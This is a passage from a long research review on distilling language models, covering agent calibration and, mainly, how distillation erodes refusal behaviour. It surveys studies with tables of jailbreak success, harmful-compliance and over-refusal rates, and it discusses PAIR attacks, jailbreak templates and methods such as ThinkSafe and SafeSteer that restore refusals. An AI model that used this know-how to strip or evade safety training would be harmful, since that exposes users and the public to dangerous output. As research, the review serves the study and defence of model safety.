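The gap can arise because the student performs worse than the teacher from the same point, as in this example, or because the student reaches situations that the teacher rarely did. Small departures from the teacher add up over a long run, as they do in a long text, and each one changes the files, messages and tool results that the student works from afterwards. The estimator then receives histories unlike those it was calibrated on.

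Calibrating the student's confidence at every step wouldn't solve the problem, because the probabilities of separate steps don't simply multiply. For two steps that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and whose successes have correlation ρ,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ]

Suppose a task has two steps and each succeeds half the time. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives a 0.25 chance that both succeed. But the true probability is 0.5 if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

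Lin and colleagues tested calibration in undistilled agents. In one experiment with chains of questions, multiplying the stated confidences overestimated the chance of success by about 0.42. Dependence between steps reduced the error by only 0.05, so the main problem was the stated confidences themselves. In experiments with up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

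Whether calibration survives distillation into a smaller agent is largely untested. Lin and colleagues found no study in their collection that measured how well estimates of final success matched outcomes on a student's runs. The closest work covers single answers or single conversation turns. On-policy distillation might reduce any loss of calibration, because the student trains on its own histories, but they found no test of that either. Such a test would need the student's runs on tasks with known outcomes, the estimates recorded during each run, and the same data from a control student trained without the teacher's signal.

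## Why does refusal behaviour weaken when a model is distilled?

Ordinary benchmarks don't test whether a model declines harmful requests, just as they don't test whether it says "I don't know". Most developers distil a model to gain a capability such as coding, mathematics or medical knowledge. Afterwards, the student may answer harmful requests that the teacher would decline, or that the student itself declined before distillation. This weakening has at least four possible causes, and each needs its own experiment.

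### Four causes and how to tell them apart

The transfer set may contain no refusals for the student to copy. For example, a team that wants a better coding model collects the teacher's answers to coding questions, which the teacher has no reason to decline. This explains why a student that never learned to refuse still doesn't after distillation, but not why a student that already refuses would stop.

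Further training may wear down refusals that the student already had. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's replies, so a refusal depends heavily on how the reply opens. Distillation for capability trains the student on thousands of replies that open helpfully. The gradient of the blended loss gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose the student opens 2% of its replies to harmless prompts with "Sorry", the teacher does so in 0.1%, and α is 0.5. The gradient on the student's logit for "Sorry" is then about 0.02 per example, which pushes the logit down. This push is weak, but it recurs in every example, and the same weights determine how the student opens its replies to harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the same replies without a teacher would produce a push about as strong.

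The teacher itself may refuse poorly. If the transfer set includes borderline requests, the student learns directly from the teacher's permissive answers. Even without such requests, the student can become more permissive by training on the teacher's harmless text, as happened when Konig and colleagues steered teachers away from refusal.

A student distilled from a reasoning model may learn to write out the same deliberation as its teacher, such as whether a request is legal, without that reasoning having much influence on whether it complies.

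| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals in the transfer set | Take a student that doesn't refuse yet, and distil one copy with the teacher's refusals in the transfer set and one without | Only the copy that saw refusals learns to refuse |
| Wear from further training | Train a control student on the same prompts with answers that don't come from the teacher | The control loses as many refusals as the distilled student |
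| Weak teacher | Distil from two equally capable teachers that differ in how often they refuse | The students differ in the same direction as their teachers |
| Wording without function | Reverse the conclusion of the student's reasoning trace before it answers | The student's answer rarely changes |

### Harmless instructions, with and without a teacher

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small instruction-tuned models, each from a larger model of the same family: Llama from 8 billion parameters to 3 billion, Gemma from 9 billion to 2 billion, and Qwen from 7 billion to 3 billion. Each student made eight passes through 11,435 harmless instructions with reference answers. The loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and to forward KL from the teacher. Control students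 trained on the reference answers alone, to measure how much refusal weakens through fine-tuning without distillation.

The researchers also varied the prompt template, the format that surrounds each instruction. A chat template uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, while the plain format put the same text under ordinary headings. The researchers then tested every student in its chat template, the format that a deployed chatbot uses.

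The table shows harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that each model answered, on two collections of such requests.

| Student and test | Before training | Control, plain | Distilled, plain | Control, chat | Distilled, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.1% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 12.2% | 29.8% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 17.8% | 19.2% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
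| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 20.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 35.2% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

The paper gives two figures for the Gemma control in plain format on SORRY-Bench, 17.8% and 28.7%. The second is the same as the figure for the Llama chat control, so it is probably a copying error. The study also used two other collections, but some of the control figures for those appear to be fractions printed as percentages.

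Most of the loss in refusal behaviour also occurred in control models trained without a teacher. On SORRY-Bench, every distilled student scored within about 2 points of the control trained in the same format, including the Gemma student whose harmful compliance tripled. On HarmBench, the Qwen students and their controls were also nearly identical, while the Gemma students were 6 points worse than the control in one format and 6 points better in the other.

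The Llama students on HarmBench are the exception. They were about 17 points worse than their controls in both formats, which could mean that the teacher did harm, but the result varied a good deal within the study. With reverse KL instead of forward KL, harmful compliance was 12.6% in the plain format and 26.6% in the chat format, much closer to the controls. A student that saw half its examples in the chat format had a harmful compliance rate of 23.1%, lower than the student that saw none. The excess may be specific to forward KL with this pair of models, or it may come from unusual training runs.

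Small size doesn't explain the loss either. Fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the reference answers in the chat format raised its harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%, while using the plain format raised it only to 12.6%. The paper describes the teachers as instruction-tuned in one place and fine-tuned in another. If the Gemma teacher had already been fine-tuned this way, it was a weak teacher of refusal, but the control shows that the student could lose its refusals without a weak teacher.

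Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different formats. They conclude that the student's format matters most, but their numbers don't clearly support this. On SORRY-Bench, the Gemma student complied with 16.9% of requests when only the teacher used the chat format, 18.3% when only the student did, and 51.4% when both did. The control that used the chat format without a teacher complied with 53.2%. So a teacher reading plain text seems to have prevented most of the damage to refusal, perhaps by keeping the student closer to its original behaviour or by making it learn less of the task.

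### Does the plain format protect refusals?

The researchers looked for the same loss inside the models. For each model, they computed a refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. They then measured the cosine similarity between the directions before and after distillation, where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 in all three students distilled in the plain format. In the chat format, it was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. In a small test with 40 harmful prompts, adding the original direction back to the plain-format students lowered harmful compliance from 7.5–15% to 5% or less.

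Budathoki and colleagues hypothesise that refusals depend partly on the chat markers around a prompt, and that training on helpful replies between the same markers weakens the link between the markers and refusal. They recommend training in the plain format, without those markers, and deploying in the chat format.

The same study also tested the students with plain prompts, where the protection mostly disappeared. On SORRY-Bench, the Qwen student distilled in the plain format complied with 57.7% of plain requests, compared with 44.9% before training and 54.1% for the student distilled in the chat format. Distillation in the plain format raised the Llama student's compliance rate from 35.2% to 50.6% and the Gemma student's from 19.9% to 41.0%. Training in the plain format therefore moves much of the damage to a format that chatbot users don't normally reach. It gives little protection once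 the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can choose the format.

Students also learned less in the plain format. The Llama student's average word overlap with reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8 in the plain format and to 29.0 in the chat format. The researchers argue that weaker learning doesn't explain the smaller loss of refusals. They note that the Llama student distilled in the plain format did worse on the task than the control trained in the chat format, but complied with more HarmBench requests (29.8% against 22.5%). That argument depends on the Llama figure that did not recur with the other divergences.

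The amount of training probably matters too. Konig and colleagues' control students lost few refusals, but they trained on at most 1,000 harmless answers, whereas the students in the template study processed more than 90,000 examples, counting repeats.

### Safe answers from a medical model

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 25,000 answers that Meditron-7B, a medical language model, had given to ordinary medical questions. They tested the teacher, the student and the untuned Llama model on harmful medical requests, 50 written by hand and 5,000 generated by another model. An automatic classifier judged the answers.

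| Model | Unsafe answers, 50 prompts | Unsafe answers, 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 46% | 47.7% |
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 66% | 48.9% |
| Student | 86% | 65.3% |

The student was clearly less safe than either of the other models. Jahan and Sun attribute this to the first cause in the table of experiments, which is that the student never saw the teacher refuse. But they had no control student trained on medical answers from another source, so their data fit the other explanations about as well.

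The teacher's own safety behaviour was also weak. The paper presents Meditron as a model with safety training, but Meditron gave unsafe answers to 33 of the 50 prompts, more than the untuned Llama model did. The same table reports that Meditron failed to refuse only 14% of the prompts. If both figures are right, more than half of its replies were both refusals and unsafe, perhaps because they began with a warning and then gave the dangerous details. A student that copied such replies would learn unsafe behaviour directly from the teacher.

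The paper's agreement figures imply that the student answered unsafely on all 33 prompts where its teacher did, because the classifier gave the two models different verdicts on exactly 10 prompts and the student had 10 more unsafe answers. This overlap is not clear evidence of inheritance, since by the same calculation 20 of the untuned model's 23 unsafe answers were also on prompts where the teacher failed. Some prompts apparently draw unsafe answers from almost any model.

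Students trained on more data were less safe, giving unsafe replies to 76% of the 50 prompts after training on 5,000 answers and 86% after 10,000. This would be expected if training gradually eroded refusals. But the untuned model already gave a substantive answer to 78% of the prompts, so it had few refusals to lose. Part of the rise may come from training that made its answers more specific and so more harmful.

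### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models in Chinese

Tests in Chinese, like the English-language tests by Kini and colleagues, gave a mixed picture of DeepSeek-R1's smaller students. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared all six students with models that they treat as the students' starting points. One task was to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions, and the other gave the models risky questions that they should refuse. Each cell gives the comparison model's figure, then the student's.

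| Family and size | Identified risky content | Refused risky questions | Gave harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0% → 0.9% |
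| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |
| Published average | 76.2% → 74.0% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 5.6% → 3.1% |

On average, the students were 2.17 points worse at identifying risky content and refused 1.29 points less often, but they gave fewer harmful answers. More than half of the fall in harmful answers comes from the smallest Qwen student, whose comparison model specialises in mathematics and had the highest rate. The students of the two comparison models that gave no harmful answers gave about six and four, based on the 463 test questions that the percentages imply.

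The decline was clearest for discrimination, where all six students became worse at identifying discriminatory content, by about 15 points on average, and refused fewer discriminatory requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion-parameter Llama student improved overall because R1's training examples contained Chinese text that the student's starting model had lacked.

Most of these comparisons don't show what distillation changed. Several of the comparison models are instruction-tuned versions that DeepSeek did not start from, as in the tests by Kini and colleagues. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student is an exception, because DeepSeek built it from the instruction-tuned model in the table. Compared with that model, the student refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful answers, but it was 4.9 points worse at identifying risky content.

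The scores for the teacher, R1, can be calculated from the paper's averages for the six students and for all seven models. R1 identified about 71% of risky content, refused about 68% of risky questions and gave harmful answers to under 1%. It refused more often than any of its students, so their lower refusal rates on this test didn't come from copying a permissive teacher.

R1, the teacher, did much worse on an English-language test. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Robust Intelligence, a subsidiary of Cisco, and the University of Pennsylvania, in which R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts taken from HarmBench. Whether R1 counts as a weak teacher therefore depends on the requests, so researchers who blame it for its students' behaviour need to test teacher and students on the same ones.

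### Do distilled models deliberate before refusing?

Reasoning models can decide whether to refuse while they write their traces. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) compares three distilled models with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly trained to reason about safety policies in its traces. The researchers found no documented safety training for the two models distilled from R1, although R1 itself had received such training on 106,000 prompts.

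Each model received 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, wrote five traces for each prompt, and gave five sampled answers after each trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table gives the average score and two standard deviations, one across all 25 answers to a prompt and one across the five answers that followed the same trace.

| Model | Average compliance | Variation for the same prompt | Variation for the same trace |
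|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 0.65 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled from a larger Qwen3 | 0.48 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The distilled models complied more often than GPT-OSS-20B. Once GPT-OSS-20B had written its trace, its decision to comply or refuse hardly varied, whereas the distilled models kept half or more of their original variation. This is roughly what one would expect if the distilled models' reasoning had less influence on their answers. The evidence isn't decisive, because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many prompts that its answers had little room to vary. GPT-OSS-20B was also the judge, so it scored its own answers, although its scores were close to another judge's on a sample of 200.

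They then looked at prompts where the outcome depended strongly on the trace. The Llama student often decided whether to refuse in its first sentence, while GPT-OSS-20B decided more gradually. One opening sentence could lead the Llama student to refuse every time, while another with nearly the same meaning led it to comply almost every time. These sentences had broadly similar effects on the Qwen student, so both students may have inherited the associations from their shared teacher, R1, but the researchers didn't test R1 itself.

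Yamaguchi and colleagues hypothesise that distillation may produce reasoning that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully function as deliberation, because the student imitates traces and is never rewarded for reasoning its way to a good decision. The comparison model, GPT-OSS-20B, is more than twice the size of the students and had explicit safety training, so either difference could explain its behaviour. A fairer comparison would train one student on R1's traces and a copy of the same starting model with reinforcement learning, using the same safety examples for both.

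### Do illicitly distilled models lack safeguards?

These findings bear on a public dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The post says that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", but a few lines later says only that they are unlikely to retain them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the White House and all the leading US laboratories have made similar accusations.

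Anthropic's evidence concerns who collected the data and what they asked for. Anthropic attributes the accounts to the laboratories using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It reports over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax, mostly about reasoning, coding and tool use. The post reports no test of the resulting models' safeguards, so the claim about safeguards is an inference.

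Part of that inference is reasonable. Answers about coding would contain few refusals of dangerous requests, so a student could learn little about refusing from them. But R1 had safety training of its own, and a laboratory could add such training after distilling from any source. Whether the distillation was illicit has no direct effect on the student's behaviour. A student distilled from a developer's own model would also lose refusals without later safety training, as the template study shows.

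The data may also have included material meant to change what the student refuses. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* makes a similar argument more cautiously. It warns that distillation may copy a model's core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". On coding, it makes the stronger claim that distilled models learn little or none of their source's safety training. It cites no data for either statement, and the Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, is not an independent source.

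The independent tests of R1 don't show whether distilling Claude weakens refusal. R1 failed on all 50 HarmBench prompts, which shows weak safeguards, but it came out in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic's post, and the post does not link R1 to the campaigns. In the Chinese-language tests, R1 refused most risky questions. Outsiders can test whether a newer model refuses harmful requests, but to find out whether distillation weakened its refusals, they would also need a version trained without Claude's answers.

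### A teacher's political refusals that did not pass on

Developers don't want their students to inherit some refusals. In July 2026, CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, reported an experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the student. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* explains that the teacher refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China, and that CTGT expected the student to pick up some of this through subliminal learning. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, reported that the student kept the behaviour of its American starting model.

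The most detailed figures available are second-hand, from *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a summary by the security company Penligent. CTGT trained the student only on finance problems. When the student made an error, the teacher wrote a short hint at that point, and the student continued its own solution. CTGT applied a reverse-KL loss to about the next 100 tokens. In the control, the student wrote its own hints.

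CTGT then tested the models on 304 prompts that paired each sensitive question with a similar but uncontroversial one. Judges scored how fully each answer dealt with the facts, and the gap is the difference in avoidance between the sensitive and uncontroversial questions.

| Model | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, own hints | +0.26 |
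| GPT-OSS-120B, teacher's hints | −1.39 |

The student's gap did not move towards the teacher's, and the control makes this a better test than comparing the teacher and student alone. But the teacher had very little opportunity to pass anything on. It wrote only hints, for at most a few hundred training examples, and the self-taught student did nearly as well at finance, so little of what the student learned came from DeepSeek in particular. The two models also belong to different families, which usually weakens subliminal transfer. Penligent reports that CTGT lists teachers and students of shared lineage, safety training and refusals of harmful requests as untested.

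The result fits the idea that a student can't copy refusals that its training data doesn't contain. A teacher solving finance or coding problems has no occasion to avoid a political question or decline a dangerous request. Distilling on such problems is therefore likely to pass on neither the teacher's censorship nor its safeguards, and the student will keep whatever refusals it already had that survive the training.

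## Can safety behaviour be taught by distillation on purpose?

When a student's training data contains no refusals for it to copy, a developer can add some by sending harmful requests to a teacher that refuses reliably and training the student on its replies. The simplest version of this method can make students less safe.

### Refusals that made students less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, as the teacher. They sent it 28,190 safety-related prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three instruction-tuned students on its answers as hard targets. They then tested the models on 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data. GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (garbled or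 irrelevant).

The teacher's jailbreak success rate was 3.1%. The table shows the students' rates and their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. "Simple refusals" refers to a second experiment that used only part of the data.

| Student and measure | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreak success | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
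| Qwen3-8B, jailbreak success | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, jailbreak success | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, maths | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |

The jailbreak figures for training on all answers come from one run per student. Over five runs, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, so their decline was consistent. Llama's four runs averaged 12.4%, almost exactly its starting rate, so its rise was not significant. Llama did become less coherent. In three of the four runs, its share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71%, and invalid answers took their place.

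About 1.8 of Qwen's 2.6 extra points came from Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were invalid. Training made more of them coherent, and the unsafe share rose by about as much as the invalid share fell. Since a model has to be able to write Swahili to give a harmful answer in it, part of Qwen's apparent loss of safety is a gain in fluency.

### Do the proposed causes fit the controls?

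Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce one another. The first is "boundary" answers, which are technically safe but engage closely with a harmful subject. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini discussed motorways and employment, then concluded that the suffering far outweighed any benefit. The Gemma student listed ideas that had appealed to Germans, including antisemitism. It had learned to write a balanced essay without learning the teacher's judgement about what to include.

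Another model, Gemma-3-12B, classified 33.1% of the teacher's answers as boundary answers, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither. Compared with the untrained models, students retrained on the simple refusals alone had jailbreak success rates 6.67 points lower for Llama and 1.71 lower for Qwen. The rate for Gemma was 6.98 points higher, less than half the earlier increase.

This is the best evidence for any of the three causes, but besides removing boundary answers, the experiment removed the answers classed as neither, a category that includes unsafe replies, and cut the training set by 43%. A control student trained on an equally small random sample would show how much of the improvement came from removing boundary answers. Boundary answers can't explain the whole increase, since Gemma's rate still more than doubled without them.

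The paper's second proposed cause is that the students amplified the teacher's weaknesses. If o1-mini failed as often on the training prompts as on the test prompts, about 870 training examples would contain unsafe answers. But the researchers did not try a second teacher or check whether the students failed on the same prompts as o1-mini, so this explanation is largely untested.

The paper's main explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases older abilities. It cites a drop of 4.6 to 7.8 points in maths as evidence. However, students trained only on simple refusals lost about as much in maths, with Llama losing slightly more. Llama and Qwen still became safer than before, so even if forgetting explains the drop in maths, that drop doesn't explain the loss of safety.

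Two other controls are more conclusive. Updating all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA produced a similar rate of 19.8%, so LoRA was not the cause. Larger students also became less safe. The rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B. The study lacks a control student trained on the same prompts with refusals from another source, so it doesn't show whether o1-mini's answers did more harm than any other fine-tuning.

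### Safe answers that contain risky reasoning

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail what can go wrong. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and answers. They kept only the examples rated safe by ReasoningShield, a classifier that checks the trace as well as the answer. They then fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 of these examples, plus 100 harmless questions with R1's answers.

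The students remained easy to jailbreak. In the PAIR attack, another model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to try to get an answer. Its success rate fell only from 66% to 54% against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, and from 92% to 90% against Qwen3-14B.

The researchers found five risky patterns in R1's responses:

- Lack of safety awareness: the trace never mentions that the request is harmful.
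- Strong vacillation: the trace mentions the harm but weighs up whether to fulfil the request anyway.
- Weak vacillation: the trace rejects the harmful request but weighs up whether to go along with its framing, for example by playing the character that a jailbreak prompt describes.
- Harmful additions: the trace gives away dangerous details on the way to a refusal.
- Inconsistency: the trace and the final answer reach different conclusions.

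Filtering removed much of the other four patterns, but the share of examples with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. Discarding half the data but none of these examples would be enough to double their share. A classifier is unlikely to reject them, since they contain nothing dangerous. But the student trains on every token of the trace, including the sentences about whether to play along.

To test whether weak vacillation weakened the student's safety, the researchers compared sets of 250 examples, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Removing the other four patterns from the filtered data didn't lower jailbreak success. Removing weak vacillation as well cut it from 45% to 21%.

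Cleaning the data afterwards removes most of it, because an example must avoid all five patterns to be kept. Only 6.6% of R1's responses did, so one response to each of the 4,000 prompts leaves about 264 examples. A set of 1,000 would need roughly 15,000 responses.

Changing the instructions to the teacher worked much better. The existing RealSafe prompt instructed R1 to look for risks and refuse clearly. The researchers' improved prompt added instructions to refuse immediately, consider no alternative way of fulfilling the request, and begin the final answer with "Sorry". They also tried short traces from GPT-4o, traces that went through a fixed checklist of harms, and a stock refusal with no reasoning. The table averages the results over the four students, and also averages jailbreak success over plain requests and two attacks. The over-refusal test is XSTest, a set of harmless requests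 that resemble harmful ones.

| Training data | Jailbreak success | Over-refusal | Maths and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| R1, default prompt, filtered | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| R1, RealSafe prompt | 11.5% | 5.5% | 65.1% |
| R1, improved prompt | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short traces | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| Checklist traces | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Stock refusal, no trace | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

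Students trained on short traces were about as safe as those trained on long ones. The extra text in the long traces mostly covered other readings of the request, such as whether the user was merely curious, and rarely affected the decision. But removing the traces altogether cut the 32-billion-parameter student's score on one maths benchmark from 92% to 52%, perhaps because the student learned that it could skip reasoning.

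Without the 100 harmless examples, jailbreak success fell to between 1.3% and 2%, but over-refusal reached up to 54.7%. The harmless training and test questions both came from XSTest, so the students may refuse other kinds of harmless request more often than the table shows.

The choice of teacher had a smaller effect than the prompt it received. With the default prompt, the jailbreak success rate was 38% for the Qwen student of R1 and 30% for the student of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The improved prompt lowered these rates to 6.7% and 14.7%.

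### ThinkSafe: refusals in the student's own words

A teacher's answers can also differ from the student's in style, length and reasoning habits, and learning those differences can weaken some of the student's other abilities. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the student as its own teacher. The researchers freeze a copy of the student and add a sentence before each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The copy then writes a reasoning trace and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts without the extra sentence. A classifier discards unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest with the extra sentence removed.

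The mathematical argument for this concerns how far the training target lies from the student's existing behaviour. Let p₀ be the student's distribution over whole answers before training, a the share of its answers that pass the filter, and p₀⁺ its distribution over only those answers. For any target distribution r made up of passing answers,

KL(r ‖ p₀) = −log a + KL(r ‖ p₀⁺)

If 20% of the student's answers to a prompt pass, a = 0.2 and any safe target lies at least 1.61 nats from the student. The student's own passing answers lie at that minimum distance, and another model's answers are farther away by the second term. The extra sentence also changes the distribution, so ThinkSafe's refusals don't exactly follow p₀⁺. Lee and colleagues prove that its targets are closer on average than a teacher's only if this distortion is small enough, and they acknowledge that a closer target doesn't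 guarantee better performance.

In their experiments, the method usually kept reasoning intact. The table compares it with two methods that use larger teachers. SafeChain trains on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and STAR-1 trains on 1,000 selected traces that another model wrote while following a safety policy. The figures for harmful answers are averages over three benchmarks, and those for reasoning are averages over four.

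| Student | Training data | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeChain | 38.9% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | None | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1% |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
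| R1 student, Llama 8B | ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

ThinkSafe gave the best safety results for Qwen3-8B but not for the Llama student. With STAR-1, the Llama student gave fewer harmful answers, but it also refused more harmless requests and reasoned less well. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged the tests, which may favour ThinkSafe slightly.

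Lee and colleagues exchanged data between two students of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, to separate the effect of model family from that of size. Training on Qwen's refusals cut the DeepSeek student's combined rate of harmful answers and over-refusals by 14.3 points, compared with 8 points when it trained on its own. But reasoning got worse in both exchanges, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on the DeepSeek student's data, compared with half a point after training on its own. Another family's refusals can teach safety well but do much more damage to other skills.

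The sentence that tells the copy to refuse is essential. When the researchers left it out, they sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has about a 3% chance of passing this filter, so the filter mostly keeps prompts that the model already handles well. The Qwen3-8B student trained on this data was slightly less safe than before this training.

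### SafeSteer: a teacher that refuses everything

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also builds the teacher from the student, but by adding a refusal direction to the student's internal activations at one layer. The resulting teacher refuses almost every harmful request, but it also refuses harmless ones, so a student that copied it fully would be useless.

SafeSteer restricts what the student can copy. The teacher first writes refusals to 160 harmless instructions. At each position, the researchers find the 200 tokens whose probability the refusal direction raises most, and each gets a vote. The 50 tokens with the most votes form the safety set. Next, the student writes eight answers of its own to each of 100 harmful prompts. The loss is a reverse KL that counts only the 50 safety tokens:

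loss = Σ over safety tokens v of q(v) log [ q(v) / p(v) ]

Unlike the full reverse KL, this partial sum is lowest when the student gives each safety token about 37% (1/e) of the teacher's probability, so it pulls the student only part of the way towards refusing. Rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to one removes that limit. When Li and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-7B became even safer but lost 3 points of general ability.

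| Model | Jailbreak success, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

These models were already fairly safe on the seven benchmarks, so the absolute gains are small, and negligible for Llama-3-8B. The average loss in general ability across knowledge, instruction following, maths and coding is also small.

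The student avoided most of its teacher's over-refusal. On 300 ordinary requests, its internal activations were almost the same as the untrained model's, while the teacher's had shifted a long way. Its scores for following ordinary instructions fell by only 0.9 to 2 points, too small a drop for a student that refused such requests. The student never trained on harmless prompts, so it was never trained to copy the teacher's refusals of them. However, the SafeSteer benchmarks don't include harmless requests that look dangerous, which are the ones models usually over-refuse.

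The choice of safety tokens was critical. When the researchers chose them from text written by an unsteered Llama-3-8B, they were mostly paragraph breaks. Training then taught the model to insert blank lines, and the success rate of jailbreaks against it rose from 1% to 75% on one benchmark.

### EOPSA: training on a few decisive tokens

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to reasoning models, which write much longer answers. The teacher is the student with an instruction to refuse added to its prompt. The student writes an answer without that instruction, and the teacher scores each token. The researchers found two problems with this kind of on-policy distillation.

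The teacher becomes less helpful the further an unsafe answer has gone. EOPSA measures this with the teacher rescue rate, the share of answers begun by the student that the teacher can still finish safely. It stops the student's text at the longest of three lengths (128, 256 or 1,024 tokens) at which the rescue rate is at least 75%. As the student becomes safer, the rate rises and training can use longer answers.

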